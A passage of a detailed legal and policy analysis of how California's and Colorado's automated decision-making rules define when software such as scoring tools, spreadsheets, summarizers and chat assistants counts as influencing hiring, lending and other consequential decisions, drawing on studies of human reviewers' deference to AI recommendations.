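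The 2024 draft's definition of ADMT included technology that "substantially facilitates" human decision-making. The draft defined this as using the output as a "key factor" in a person's decision, for example when a human reviewer uses a score as a primary factor. Under this wording, the loan officer who relied heavily on the score would have been using ADMT even if she also read the file carefully.

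ICLE, a law and economics think tank, objected in its comments to the agency that even basic spreadsheet analyses could qualify if they substantially facilitated a business decision. The agency's draft had already partly answered this with two examples about promotions. In the first, which counted as ADMT, a business runs a regression in a spreadsheet to find the characteristics its best managers share, then promotes junior staff who have them. In the second, a manager uses a spreadsheet to add up the scores that colleagues gave each employee. This did not count, because the spreadsheet only organised human judgments. The distinction is a good one because it depends on where the judgment comes from, not on the kind of program. But it doesn't cover a manager who combines the two methods, and ICLE was right that businesses had to guess what "key factor" meant.

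The final text covers only technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making. A business substantially replaces human decision-making if it uses the output to make a decision without human involvement, and a person counts as involved only if they meet three conditions:

- They know how to interpret and use the output.
- They review and analyze the output and any other information relevant to the decision.
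- They have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

Under the regulations' definition, software that settles 95% of cases in practice has not "substantially" replaced the people who used to settle them if a competent person reviews each case and could change the result. In ordinary English, it would have. The word mostly serves to cover systems whose human reviewers do not meet the three conditions, which are close to those in the guidelines of Europe's data protection authorities. Colorado's new law, by contrast, can cover a tool that only assists a person's decision.

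The agency's staff expected the narrower ADMT rules to cut businesses' first-year compliance costs from $834 million to $143 million and to exclude about 90% of the businesses initially covered, CalMatters reported in May 2025. The change from "facilitate" to "replace" can't account for all of this, because the agency also removed behavioral advertising and the training of AI models from the rules at about the same time.

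The new wording can also cover too much. Suppose a hospital's website automatically rejects nursing applicants who say they have no nursing licence. This is probably ADMT, because the software processes personal information, no person reviews the answer and the applicant doesn't get the job. Yet the law already requires the licence, so the rejection takes no judgment. By contrast, a hospital can stay outside the regulations if a recruiter reads each application next to a machine-generated ranking, even if the recruiter nearly always follows the ranking.

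The email case probably falls on the same side as that recruiter, although two of the conditions raise questions. The manager can read the assistant's answer, but knowing how to interpret it might require knowing that such assistants can be confidently wrong. She read one application closely and skimmed nine, and it is doubtful that skimming amounts to reviewing and analyzing. She clearly has the authority. If a regulator decided that skimming wasn't enough, her firm would have used ADMT on the applicants she passed over without notifying them.

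Those applicants would have as much trouble finding out as applicants in New York do. California's trigger also depends on a reviewer's state of mind and work habits, which are even harder to observe than the weight given to a score.

### Does a reviewer make the decision human?

Both sets of rules assume that a competent person with the relevant information and the power to disagree will make their own decision. The most direct experimental test of this assumption concerns hiring.

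In a University of Washington experiment, Wilson, Sim and colleagues (*No Thoughts Just AI*, 2025) asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations. The résumés were of similar quality, and names and memberships indicated whether a candidate was White, Black, Hispanic or Asian. Some participants worked alone, while others saw recommendations from a simulated AI that was neutral, moderately biased or severely biased in favour of one group. Because the researchers had set the bias themselves, they could measure how much it affected the reviewers' decisions.

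According to a summary in HR Dive, participants picked White and non-White applicants equally often when they had no AI recommendations or neutral ones. When the AI was moderately biased, they favoured the same group as it did, to the same degree. With a severely biased AI, people's choices were only slightly less biased than the recommendations, and they picked the favoured group up to 90% of the time. TechRepublic's *Recruiters Follow AI's Biased Hiring Recommendations 90% of the Time, Research Says* adds that even people who rated the AI as poor or unimportant shifted their choices by nearly 50 percentage points in some conditions. Taking a test of their unconscious associations first helped a little, making participants 13% more likely to choose candidates whose race did not fit the usual stereotype for the job.

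These participants could read the recommendation and the résumés and choose any candidate. A real employer whose reviewers worked this way could make a good case that it met all three of California's conditions. If so, the regulations would not apply, even though the process passed on nearly all of a severe racial bias.

The experiment was limited in that participants were not hiring for a real job. The candidates were also about equally good, so following the AI's recommendation was a harmless way to break a tie in any single case, and the bias was visible only across many cases. Recruiters might have resisted if the AI had recommended a clearly weaker candidate. But choices between similar candidates are common in hiring, and a recruiter who makes them one at a time would have difficulty noticing a pattern.

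Professional recruiters can also become inattentive when they review AI recommendations. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua hired 181 recruiters to review 44 résumés and randomly varied the quality of the AI recommendations. Recruiters with the better AI assessed the applications less accurately than those with the worse one. They spent less time on each résumé and were more likely to accept the recommended candidate automatically, while recruiters with the weaker AI stayed alert and learned to work around its mistakes. If this holds generally, human review will tend to weaken as software improves. A firm could then meet California's conditions at first and later fall out of compliance without changing its procedures.

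*Human–AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision Making* (2023), by Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc, reports three experiments in the Netherlands with 605, 904 and 1,345 participants, the last group being civil servants. Participants were no more inclined to follow advice from an algorithm than the same advice from a human expert. This weakens the claim that people defer to machines in particular. They may defer to advice in general, and an employer that replaced the software with a biased consultant might get the same results. The legal test would still be flawed, because it treats the reviewer as the real decision-maker even if the reviewer defers to any advice they are given.

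The best evidence that review can work comes from a software fault at a child protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The hotline used software to score the risk to the child in each call, and the fault made it show some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found that the call workers, who did not know about the fault, were less likely to follow the recommendation when the score was wrong. The workers had heard the call and could compare the score with what the caller told them. The résumé screeners had no such check, because they saw the same documents that the AI was supposed to have assessed.

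*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), a review of 106 experiments by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, supports this explanation. On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two working alone, especially when the task was to make a decision. The combination usually beat both when people alone did better than the AI alone, but adding a person usually made the result worse when the AI was better. A reviewer therefore improves accuracy mainly when they know or can judge something that the software can't. The law has aims besides accuracy, since an applicant may also want someone who can hear an objection and answer for the result, which a person can do even when the software is more accurate.

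When people see an AI's suggestion can also affect how often they follow its mistakes. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this with 199 people in *To Trust or to Think* (2021). Some participants had to decide before seeing the suggestion, while others had to wait for it or ask for it. These participants followed wrong suggestions less often than those who were given a suggestion with an explanation, though they still followed some, and they liked these designs least. An employer could easily copy the first design by having recruiters record their own view of an application before the ranking appears. Neither California's three conditions nor the European guidelines require this.

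The European and Californian rules set no minimum time for a human review, and longer reviews cost more. An employer with as many applications as NYU Langone, about 368,500 in a year, would need around 3,100 hours to give each one 30 seconds, or the work of one and a half full-time employees. At five minutes each, it would need about 30,700 hours, or fifteen employees, but it could describe its process to a regulator in the same words.

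## Colorado's "consequential decision" and how much influence counts

California's rules stop applying once a competent person reviews the software's output. Colorado's legislators instead based coverage on the software's influence, so software can be covered even if a person made the final decision. They repealed the first version of this test before it took effect and wrote a second.

### The 2024 act and its repeal

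Under SB 24-205, Colorado's AI act of 2024, a software output was a "substantial factor" in a decision if it assisted the decision and was capable of altering the outcome, whether or not it did. If a loan officer read an applicant's file alongside a software score, and would have refused the loan on the file alone, the act still covered the score because the score could have changed her mind.

The act attached heavy duties to this wide trigger. ZwillGen's *Colorado Pares Back Its AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis, lists risk management programs, annual impact assessments, public statements about AI use and a duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination. Davis Polk's *Colorado repeals and replaces landmark AI Act, publishes draft rules* (2026) counts several of these among the act's most controversial elements. Governor Jared Polis convened a working group to address the objections, and legislators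 adopted several of its recommendations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF). They had already postponed the act's start to June 2026. In April 2026 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, sued over the act, and on May 14 Polis signed SB 26-189, which replaced it.

The new act applies to decisions made from January 1, 2027. It drops the risk programs, the assessments and the separate duty to avoid discrimination, although ordinary discrimination law still applies. A deployer must post a notice that it uses covered software. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer must explain the software's role within 30 days and tell the person how to correct their data and ask for a human review, which it must provide only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

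The working group also replaced "substantial factor" with "materially influence". Mondaq's *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework* describes the new wording as a higher bar, although MultiState had ranked "substantial factor" as the higher of the two.

### Seven domains and a pricing clause

Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* stacks several definitions, which Zweifel-Keegan calls "nesting-doll definitions". Automated decision-making technology is software that processes personal data and produces output that people use to "make, guide, or assist" a decision about someone. It is covered only if someone uses it to materially influence a consequential decision. That decision must in turn relate to a person's access to, selection for or pay in one of seven covered domains:

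- education;
- employment, if the work creates or may create an employer-employee relationship;
- renting or buying a home in Colorado;
- financial or lending services;
- insurance, including pricing and claims;
- health care;
- essential government services and public benefits.

The 2024 act also covered legal services. Because of the condition on employment, a delivery platform that closes an independent contractor's account is probably outside the act, although the Amsterdam court applied Article 22 of the GDPR to Uber drivers in much the same position.

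The act also covers less than the list suggests. Hospitals and other organisations subject to the federal health privacy law HIPAA are exempt from most of the act, but it still applies to their employment decisions and imposes some duties to inform patients. Insurers subject to Colorado's separate statute on insurance algorithms count as compliant with the act in their insurance business. Most of the regulation in these two domains therefore comes from other laws.

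The act applies more broadly to hiring than the other laws discussed so far. It protects job applicants who live in Colorado and anyone considered for an opportunity there, so the ten applicants in the email case would be protected if the job were in Denver. Virginia's bill left it doubtful whether such applicants were covered. Zweifel-Keegan notes that Colorado's act has no minimum business size and includes nonprofits, so a charity with four employees can be required to give the same notices as a bank.

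A separate clause deals with prices, pay and other terms. Under it, a decision that gives someone different terms is consequential only if it is reasonably likely to "materially limit, delay, effectively deny, or otherwise fundamentally alter" their access to the domain. The 2024 act covered the cost or terms of housing more directly. The new act's clause probably doesn't cover a landlord who uses software to add $40 to one tenant's $1,600 monthly rent, but it probably does cover one who adds $500. A $150 increase might force out one tenant and not another, so the landlord would have to guess what each can afford.

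Pay decisions are harder to classify because the act mentions compensation twice. Decisions about "compensation for" a covered domain count without condition, but differentiated compensation also appears in the pricing clause, where it counts only if it limits access. An employer whose software recommends a 2% raise for one worker and 4% for another could argue that only the pricing clause applies, and a court would have to decide which clause governs.

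### "Materially influence" and its circular exclusions

An output materially influences a decision if it affects the outcome and its part in the decision is more than de minimis (negligible). The act does not count uses that are merely clerical, trivial or incidental. ZwillGen concludes that software must now affect the outcome, whereas under the 2024 act it only had to be capable of doing so.

The text is less clear than that. It says an output can affect the outcome by "ranking, scoring, recommending" and similar means, or by otherwise changing "how a consequential decision is made". Suppose software recommends rejecting an applicant whom the recruiter would have rejected anyway. If affecting the outcome means changing the result, the software did not affect it. But a lawyer could argue that it did if the recruiter used the recommendation, because recommending is one of the listed ways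 to affect an outcome. Unlike California's rules, the act has no general exemption for decisions that a human reviews. ZwillGen thinks a company whose reviewers really exercise independent judgment might still argue that its software has no material influence.

Some of the exclusions are circular. Routine processes such as scheduling and customer service triage are not consequential decisions, provided that they do not "materially influence" someone's access to a covered domain. But the definition of "materially influence" refers to an output's role in a consequential decision, which is the term the company is trying to apply. The exclusions for narrow procedural tasks and routine school administration are also circular because they use the term "consequential decision" directly.

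A company can often avoid the circularity by starting from the final decision. If software schedules job interviews, the hiring decision is clearly consequential, and the company can check whether the schedule affected who got the job. If it did not, the exclusion applies but is unnecessary, because the act does not cover software that does not influence a consequential decision.

This method fails when the routine process may itself be the important decision. The act lists "classroom personalization" as routine. Suppose a school's software gives one pupil easier mathematics exercises for two years, and she falls too far behind to take the advanced course. The software may have deprived her of an educational opportunity, but there is no later decision about her for the method to start from. Incomplete loan applications are also hard to classify. The American Financial Services Association,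 which represents consumer lenders, asked the state to confirm that software may reject an application with a missing income field without coming under the act. That seems sensible, since checking for a missing field involves no judgment about the applicant. But a rejection is a denial, and the exclusion for routine processes doesn't cover those that materially influence a denial.

### Two draft standards and one presumption

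The legislature let the state's Attorney General clarify "materially influence" through rules, including presumptions and examples. On August 11, 2026, the Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) offered two standards and asked the public to choose between them. The standards differ in what makes a factor de minimis and in how a business can show that its software's output was de minimis.

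| | Standard 1 | Standard 2 |
|---|---|---|
| When is an output de minimis? | When its impact is only trifling, trivial or incidental | When it is not a "substantial factor" |
| What if other factors mattered more? | The output can still count | The output may be de minimis if they played a significantly larger role |
| What can a business prove to rebut the presumption? | That the output was de minimis, or that nobody consulted or used it | That the output was de minimis |
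| What evidence helps? | Examples include a judgment recorded before the output appeared and a fixed cut-off such as a minimum grade average; other persuasive evidence also counts | Independent review of substantial other information, a result consistent with that information, authority to decide, and knowledge of the subject |

Standard 2 reuses the repealed act's phrase "substantial factor" but gives it a narrower meaning. It excludes influences that are neither trifling nor substantial in the ordinary sense, which Standard 1 covers. In the New York example, a score with a weight of 20% reversed about one pair of applicants in five. That score would almost certainly count under Standard 1, but under Standard 2 an employer could argue that the other criteria, with a combined weight of 80%, played a significantly larger role.

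The law firm Fisher Phillips said in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* that the choice of standard would determine whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered. The legal blog Byte Back (2026) said the main difference is how hard it is to rebut the presumption, and expected companies to find it easier to stay outside the act under Standard 2.

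The presumption itself is identical in both. It applies to rankings, scores, recommendations, predictions and other inferences, and to outputs that set a threshold or narrow the available options. The state would presume material influence if three things were true:

- The output was about the person concerned.
- The decision-maker reviewed it before or during the decision, or someone used it to screen the information the decision-maker saw.
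- The output was consistent with the outcome.

These conditions fit the email case awkwardly. The assistant named one applicant, and the manager turned down seven others whom it had not mentioned. The output was arguably not about those seven, so the presumption might not help them. If she had asked for a ranking of all ten, the presumption would probably have applied to all seven, unless one of the act's exclusions for ordinary software covered the assistant.

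The evidence that rebuts the presumption matters as much as the presumption itself. Under Standard 1, employers would have benefited from having reviewers record their own view before seeing the output, which reduced overreliance in the experiment by Buçinca and colleagues. Standard 2's four kinds of evidence are much closer to California's three conditions for human involvement. An employer could therefore produce most of the evidence Standard 2 requires even if its reviewers deferred to software as much as the résumé screeners did in the University of Washington experiment.

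### The October draft and the adopted rules

The Attorney General chose Standard 2 in an interim draft published on October 6. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) says the draft kept all three conditions of the presumption but widened the evidence that could rebut it. That evidence now included hard cut-offs that a business applies consistently, independent review of substantial information, and other records made at the time.

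This is close to what the lenders had requested. In *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (SB 26-189) Rules* (2026), AFSA asked the state to combine Standard 2's definition of a de minimis factor with Standard 1's more generous list of evidence. AFSA pointed out that Standard 1's examples were alternatives, so one might be enough, while the "and" in Standard 2's list suggested that a business needed all four.

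Staney (2026) reports in *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof*, a newsletter for recruiters, that the Attorney General adopted final rules on November 19. He quotes a presumption that covers scores, rankings, classifications and recommendations about a person that the deployer reviewed "before or during the decision-making process". He does not mention the drafts' condition that the output be consistent with the outcome. If the final rules lack it, the presumption is wider, because it also applies when the reviewer rejected the software's advice.

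### Hypothetical: 700 recommended rejections

This invented example uses the presumption in the August and October drafts. An employer has 1,000 applicants, and its software recommends rejecting 700. Reviewers working alone would have rejected 650 of those 700. After seeing the recommendations, they reject 690. For simplicity, the example leaves out the other 300 applicants and assumes that the recommendations never make reviewers more lenient.

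| Applicants the software recommended rejecting | Number | Did the software change the result? | Does the presumption apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejected with or without the software | 650 | No | Yes |
| Rejected only because of the software | 40 | Yes | Yes |
| Advanced despite the software | 10 | No | No |

The presumption applies to all 690 rejections, because each recommendation was about an individual, a reviewer saw it, and the result matched it. The software changed 40 of them, or about 6%. If affecting the outcome means changing the result, the act should cover only those 40 decisions in the table.

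Under Standard 1, the employer could try to rebut the presumption by showing that its reviewers recorded a judgment before they saw the recommendation. For 650 applicants the recorded judgment would be "reject", which is good evidence that the software didn't matter. For the other 40 it would be "advance", followed by a change of mind. This evidence would rebut the presumption for the 650 but not for the 40, which is the right result.

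Under Standard 2, the employer could instead show that its reviewers read each application, understood the job and had the authority to advance anyone. The 40 people who would have advanced without the software were probably borderline applicants, so their applications would also be consistent with rejection. This evidence might exclude all 690 applicants from the law's coverage, including those 40. The more borderline an applicant is, the easier it is to justify rejecting them on their file, and the more likely the software is to have changed the decision.

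An employer could measure the overall effect by hiding the recommendation from reviewers for a random sample of applicants. The reviewers should then reject about 93% of the applicants the software would reject, instead of nearly 99%. This would show that the software influences decisions, but it would not identify the 40.

The act's notices reduce the harm of covering too many people. An employer has to post the general notice before it uses the software, when nobody can know whose result will change, so the notice has to address all applicants. Sending explanations to 690 people in order to reach 40 is wasteful but not very expensive once the system exists. The 2024 act's impact assessments would have made the same over-inclusion much more expensive.

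### Objections from business and from consumer groups

The US Chamber of Commerce objects that the presumption "conflates correlation with causation". It applies even when a trained reviewer reaches the same conclusion as the software for her own reasons, so a more accurate tool triggers it more often. In the hypothetical, if the software had recommended rejecting exactly the applicants whom reviewers would have rejected alone, the presumption would have applied to every rejection although the software had changed none. The Chamber adds that the act requires an output to affect the outcome, and agreement does not prove that it did.

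This is a good objection to treating agreement as proof, but a rebuttable presumption only decides who has to produce the evidence. A rejected applicant cannot know what a recruiter would have done without a score, but the employer can record it. The state would also struggle to find out, because only the Attorney General can enforce the act's notice and review duties, and the legislature's appropriation assumed that his department would need only 0.4 of an additional full-time employee.

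The Chamber has a stronger point about how a business can rebut the presumption. Under the August text of Standard 2, a business could do so only by showing that the output was a de minimis factor. It had no express route for showing that an output weighed heavily with the reviewer but did not change the result, although the act requires both more than de minimis weight and an effect on the result. The Chamber's proposed remedy would do more than fix this. It would remove the agreement condition and make the reviewer's authority, knowledge and independent review the test, which would bring Colorado close to California. Removing the condition without that substitute would widen the presumption, because the state would no longer need to show agreement.

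Financial firms had more specific complaints. AFSA wanted fixed rules, such as a bankruptcy trigger or a minimum credit score, to count as evidence against material influence. This makes sense for bankruptcy, a fact the software looks up. But a credit score is itself a model's output, and a fixed cut-off gives that output complete control over the result. The SCHUFA judgment treated a bank's near-automatic reliance on a score as a reason to apply the law, while AFSA's proposal would make it a reason not to. If the October draft's "hard cut-offs" include credit scores, Colorado has moved towards AFSA's view.

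AFSA also reported that one member expected to spend four to six months and more than $200,000 preparing for ten to fifteen employment decisions a year. That is at least $13,000 per decision in the first year. A firm with so few decisions could avoid the expense by not showing its reviewers a score. Still, the figure suggests that the process behind the general notice is expensive, though the notice itself is cheap.

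Standard 2 lets an output be de minimis if other factors played a "significantly larger role". In its *Comments on the Proposed Automated Decision-Making Technology and Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service* (2026), SIFMA, the securities industry's trade association, proposed changing this to "a significant role". In the New York example, the software score had a weight of 40% and made Anna beat Ben, but the interview and experience also played a significant role. Under SIFMA's wording, the employer could therefore call the score de minimis even though it decided who got the job.

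SIFMA also argued that using software to sort applications for human review should not count as material influence. That would exempt some of the strongest influence software can have, since a person may never see the applicants it screens out. ZwillGen thinks tools that filter out candidates before human review are almost certainly covered.

In July, before the two standards existed, EPIC, CFA and Fairplay's *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, Consumer Federation of America* (2026) accepted the statutory definition of "materially influence" but argued that a narrow reading of "consequential decision" would leave loopholes. The three consumer groups asked the state to list more examples of consequential decisions, including choosing whom to lay off, placing pupils in advanced courses, deciding who may work remotely and assigning tenants to particular flats. They also wanted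 the rules to specify that a human "rubber stamp" does not exempt a company.

The groups' best argument is that people who suspect discrimination need to know that software was involved and what data it used before they can bring a claim under other laws. A wide trigger gives them that information, and the groups also argued that it was justified because legislators had already cut the act back heavily to ease the burden on business. Layoffs clearly belong in the employment domain, but some of the other proposals go beyond what rules can do. The groups would include uses that might harm a person's emotional or reputational well-being. However, the act limits consequential decisions to its seven domains, and the Attorney General can clarify that list but not extend it. The groups would also judge whether an outcome is adverse by how the affected person perceives it, which a company could not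 reliably predict.

According to EPIC, its counsel Kara Williams testified at the October 26 hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers continue to avoid responsibility. Standard 2's treatment of borderline applicants partly supports that criticism.

### The xAI lawsuit

xAI filed its case against the 2024 act, which no longer exists in that form. The training company AI CERTs reported in June that a federal court had stayed enforcement while it considered xAI's claims under the First Amendment, which protects free speech. In October, Mills (2026), in *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, described enforcement as still suspended. Both accounts are brief, and neither explains whether a stay obtained against the old act would prevent enforcement of the new one.

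xAI would probably have to revise its complaint to attack SB 26-189, since the duty to avoid algorithmic discrimination and the impact assessments are gone. It could still argue that the required notices and explanations compel speech. The Attorney General has continued to prepare for enforcement. Crenshaw quotes his October promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while businesses adapt, but complains that such a statement does not bind him. Companies asked for a delay of nine months or more, and the October draft kept January 1, 2027.

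## Colorado's exclusions for spreadsheets, summaries and chat assistants

Colorado's "materially influence" test applies only to automated decision-making technology (ADMT), but the state's definition of ADMT is broad enough to include most office programs. For example, a program that adds up interviewers' marks for a job applicant processes personal data and produces information that helps someone make a decision. Colorado's act therefore excludes from the definition fourteen listed technologies, tools for summarizing and similar tasks, and chat assistants that meet two conditions. Its definition of "consequential decision" repeats some of these exclusions in different words.

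A program that meets any one of the exclusions isn't ADMT, so an employer using it owes applicants no notice, explanation or human review under the act, however much the program affected the result.

### Spreadsheets that "do not use" machine learning

The fourteen technologies include calculators, databases, firewalls, spell-checking and spam filtering. The act excludes spreadsheets only if they "require human analysis" and do not use machine learning, foundation models (roughly, general-purpose models) or large language models.

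The condition about human analysis is sensible. If a formula rejects every applicant with a total below 60, nobody analyzes anything and the exclusion doesn't apply. The condition about machine learning is harder to defend, because it depends on how the vendor builds the program. Suppose an employer uses a spreadsheet to add up interviewers' marks and hires the applicant with the highest total. The vendor then adds a language model assistant to the program, but the employer ignores it and hires the person it would have hired anyway.

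Whether the employer keeps the exclusion depends on what "spreadsheets" means. If it means the program, the update ends the exclusion for every file in the company. If it means the individual file, the exclusion ends only when someone uses a model in that file. The second reading fits the law's aim better, but the statute doesn't settle the question. A file could also start using a model without anyone choosing to, for example if the program fills in missing cells automatically.

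Without the exclusion, the presumption of material influence in the state's August draft rules would apply, because the total is a score about a named person, the manager saw it and the outcome matched it. The employer would have good arguments against the presumption, since the addition was clerical and the judgment came from the interviewers, but a manager who added the same marks on a calculator would not need to make any.

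Only the spreadsheet exclusion has this condition, as CCIA's *Automated Decision-Making Technology Rulemaking* (2026) points out. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, asked the state to confirm that spam filters and spell-checkers stay excluded when they use machine learning. The drafting history supports CCIA's reading. The Colorado AI Policy Work Group (2026), which the governor convened, listed the technologies in one sentence with the condition at the end, so the condition could have applied to more than spreadsheets. Legislators split the sentence into a lettered list and attached the condition to spreadsheets alone.

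CCIA is clearly right about spell-checkers, but databases are harder. A database can hold the same table of applicants as a spreadsheet, and some databases can also call a language model to fill in a column. If a model fills a column headed "suitability, 1 to 10", the spreadsheet loses its exclusion, but the database, on a literal reading, keeps it. CCIA proposes making the exclusions depend on a technology's function. Applied consistently, this would also limit the database exclusion, because a database's function is to store and retrieve records, not to grade people. The same approach would have worked for spreadsheets, as California's draft examples about promotions showed.

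In October, Crenshaw, writing for the US Chamber of Commerce, asked for another exclusion. He wanted the state to confirm that the act doesn't cover tools that apply fixed criteria set by people, such as "if-then" cut-offs, because these tools involve no discretion. This would exempt the spreadsheet formula that rejects everyone who scores below 60, even though it fails the statute's condition about human analysis. The argument is reasonable if people assigned the scores, but if a model did, it has the same weakness as the lenders' argument about credit-score cut-offs.

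### Tools that people use "solely" to summarize

The act also excludes a tool that an individual uses "solely" for tasks such as summarizing, translating, drafting or organizing information "for human review of administrative processing". The "of" is probably a mistake for "or". It appears in the work group's text, and the legislature and the Department of Law both repeated it. Read literally, the exclusion would cover few summaries, because a manager who reads a summary of a job application is not reviewing administrative processing.

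Legislators added "by an individual" to the work group's wording. A recruiter who asks an assistant to summarize one long application easily fits that phrase. An employer whose system summarizes every application before anyone opens it probably fits less well, which makes sense because any flaw in that system affects every applicant.

"Solely" refers to how someone uses the tool, not what it can do, so a general-purpose assistant can qualify for the exclusion. The exclusion would cover the manager with ten applications in her inbox if she asked her assistant to summarize them, but not if she asked which looked strongest. Asking for summaries with the strongest applicants first would also fall outside it, because she would be using the assistant for more than summarizing.

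But a summary can influence a decision without ranking anyone. An assistant that reduces a four-page application to six lines leaves out some details and rewords others. Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics measured how such summaries can differ between men and women in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (2025). He made male and female versions of the care records of 617 older people from a London local authority, changing only the gender. Language models then summarized both versions, producing 48 pairs of summaries for each record, or 29,616 in total. Rickman compared the male and female summaries for sentiment, word frequency and themes.

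Meta's Llama 3 showed no gender differences on any measure, two older models from 2019 showed some, and Google's Gemma showed the largest. Gemma's summaries of the male versions focused more on physical and mental health problems and used words such as "disabled", "unable" and "complex" more often. Gemma was also more likely to play down women's needs. In one case it described a man as having a complex medical history and poor mobility, but described a woman with the same record as independent despite her limitations.

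Rickman did not test whether social workers would have given the women less care. Both newer models date from 2024, so current assistants may behave differently. Still, councils allocate care according to need, and a social worker who reads only the summary will see less need in the woman's case. The social worker would also have no reason to suspect a problem, because the woman's summary seems reasonable unless compared with the man's. An agency could have avoided the difference by choosing Llama 3 over Gemma, but Colorado's exclusion applies equally to both.

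The act's second exclusion for summaries, in the definition of "consequential decision", is stricter. It applies only if the system does not produce a score, recommendation, prediction or "other inference" that materially influences the outcome. In its August notice, the Colorado Department of Law proposed to define "other inference" as any opinion, characterization or non-objective conclusion. "Independent despite her limitations" is a characterization, so a social worker who relied on that summary would probably lose this exclusion, but she could still use the first one. Under both standards proposed in the notice, the output of tools used solely to summarize falls outside the material influence test.

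A regulator could argue that a tool does more than summarize when it characterizes people. That argument would apply to Gemma's summaries, but also to nearly every other summary of a person, so the exclusion would protect almost nothing. A better condition would be that the decision-maker has also read the original record. One of the notice's proposed standards already listed, as a factor in judging influence, whether the decision-maker saw the primary evidence or only the software's output. With this condition, the exclusion would protect a social worker who uses a summary to refresh her memory, but not one who decides from the summary alone. The drawback is that people often use summaries to avoid reading the original.

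The act also excludes "search" from consequential decisions, without any condition. If the manager types "warehouse experience" into her mailbox, a search function that uses a language model might return four of the ten applications. If she reads only those four, the search has eliminated six applicants, which is more influence than most summaries have. The statute lists "search" beside advertising, marketing, product recommendations and content moderation, so legislators were probably thinking of search engines and online shops. A court could limit the word to those uses, but the text doesn't require it to.

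### Chat assistants and the acceptable use policy

The exclusion for chat assistants covers technology that "communicates with consumers" in natural language to give them information, make recommendations, answer questions or generate other content. It has two conditions:

- The technology is not "contracted, advertised, marketed, configured, or intended by a person" for use in a consequential decision.
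- An acceptable use policy, the vendor's rules about what users may do with the service, prohibits the use of its content in such decisions.

A public chatbot communicates with consumers, while an assistant in a company's email program communicates with employees. The work group's text didn't include the words "with consumers" here, and their addition suggests that legislators wanted to leave workplace tools out of the exclusion. But the act defines "consumer" to include an employee, so on a literal reading the email assistant communicates with a consumer whenever it answers an employee.

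Legislators presumably included employees to protect them from their employers' decisions, and the act's definitions apply only "unless the context otherwise requires". A court could therefore decide that the manager is not a consumer when she is choosing whom to hire. The literal reading also has an odd result in small firms, where the exclusion might be available when an employee asks the assistant about ten applicants but not when the owner does, because the owner isn't an employee.

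The words "intended by a person" cause a bigger problem. CCIA notes that the five verbs are alternatives, so any one of them defeats the exclusion. If "a person" includes the user, the exclusion has almost no effect, because a manager who uses an assistant's answer to help choose whom to hire nearly always intends to do so. If it does not include the user, the exclusion is far too broad, because it removes the technology from the definition of ADMT for everyone, including an employer that breaks the vendor's policy. An employer whose managers ranked every applicant with a general chatbot would have no duties to them under the act, while a competitor that bought a product made for hiring would have to send notices and explanations.

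The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Pre-Rulemaking Informal Input* (2026) and CCIA's letter, both dated July 13, asked the state to specify that a deployer's own intent does not "retroactively defeat" a developer's exclusion. The request is understandable, since a developer can't control what a deployer intends. The statute also gives it some support, because it uses "individual" for the human user in the summarizing exclusion but "person" in this one. But the statute also uses "person" for deployers, so the word seems to include at least employers.

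Counting the user's intent would also burden vendors little, because other parts of the act already limit their duties to the uses for which they market a product. The exclusion mainly matters to employers, so the wide reading of "a person" seems better, even though it leaves the exclusion with little effect. The state could also let the vendor keep the exclusion while the employer loses it, but that fits poorly with the statute, which defines a technology as ADMT or not regardless of who is asking.

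Some cases are clear on either reading. If an employer gives the assistant standing instructions to grade each application against a job description, the employer has configured it for hiring. If a vendor's advertisement shows a manager comparing résumés, the vendor has marketed it for hiring, even if its policy prohibits that use. The dispute is mainly about one-off questions like the manager's.

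The acceptable use policy must be a prohibition, so a policy that allows an assistant to be used in hiring if a person checks the answer would not be enough. Both industry letters asked the state to accept a general ban in the terms of service without requiring the vendor to monitor users. If the state also agreed that users' intent doesn't count, a vendor could remove applicants' right to notice by adding one sentence to a document that few managers read. Not requiring monitoring would be reasonable, because a vendor would have to inspect its customers' private documents to find out who was comparing job applicants. But this is also a good reason not to let the policy determine the employer's duties.

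### Who answers for a model inside another company's product

The email case can involve the model's maker, the email supplier and the manager's firm. Under the act, a company is a developer if it sells covered ADMT, makes a component intended or marketed for covered ADMT, or substantially modifies ADMT so that it becomes covered. Developers must give deployers a description of intended uses, the categories of training data, known limitations, and instructions for use, monitoring and human review.

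Under Colorado's law, a company that makes a component is not a developer if someone else integrates it into covered ADMT without the company's "actual knowledge". Developers must provide documentation only if they marketed, configured, contracted or sold the product for use in consequential decisions. A developer that learns a customer is using its product for such decisions has duties only if that use is consistent with the intended and contracted uses. Developers are liable under the state's discrimination laws only for uses that they intended, documented, marketed or otherwise provided for. Under the EU AI Act, by contrast, a company that gives a general system a high-risk purpose can become responsible as its provider.

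The table below shows how this works for one general-purpose model used in both an email assistant and an app sold for screening job applicants, assuming that no exclusion applies and that the output materially influences the decision.

| | Email assistant | Hiring app |
|---|---|---|
| Company that trained the model | No documentation | Documentation if it intended or marketed the model for such apps, but not if it didn't know of the integration |
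| Company that sells the product | No documentation unless it marketed or sold the assistant for such decisions | Full documentation |
| Employer | Notice, explanation and, where commercially reasonable, human review | The same |

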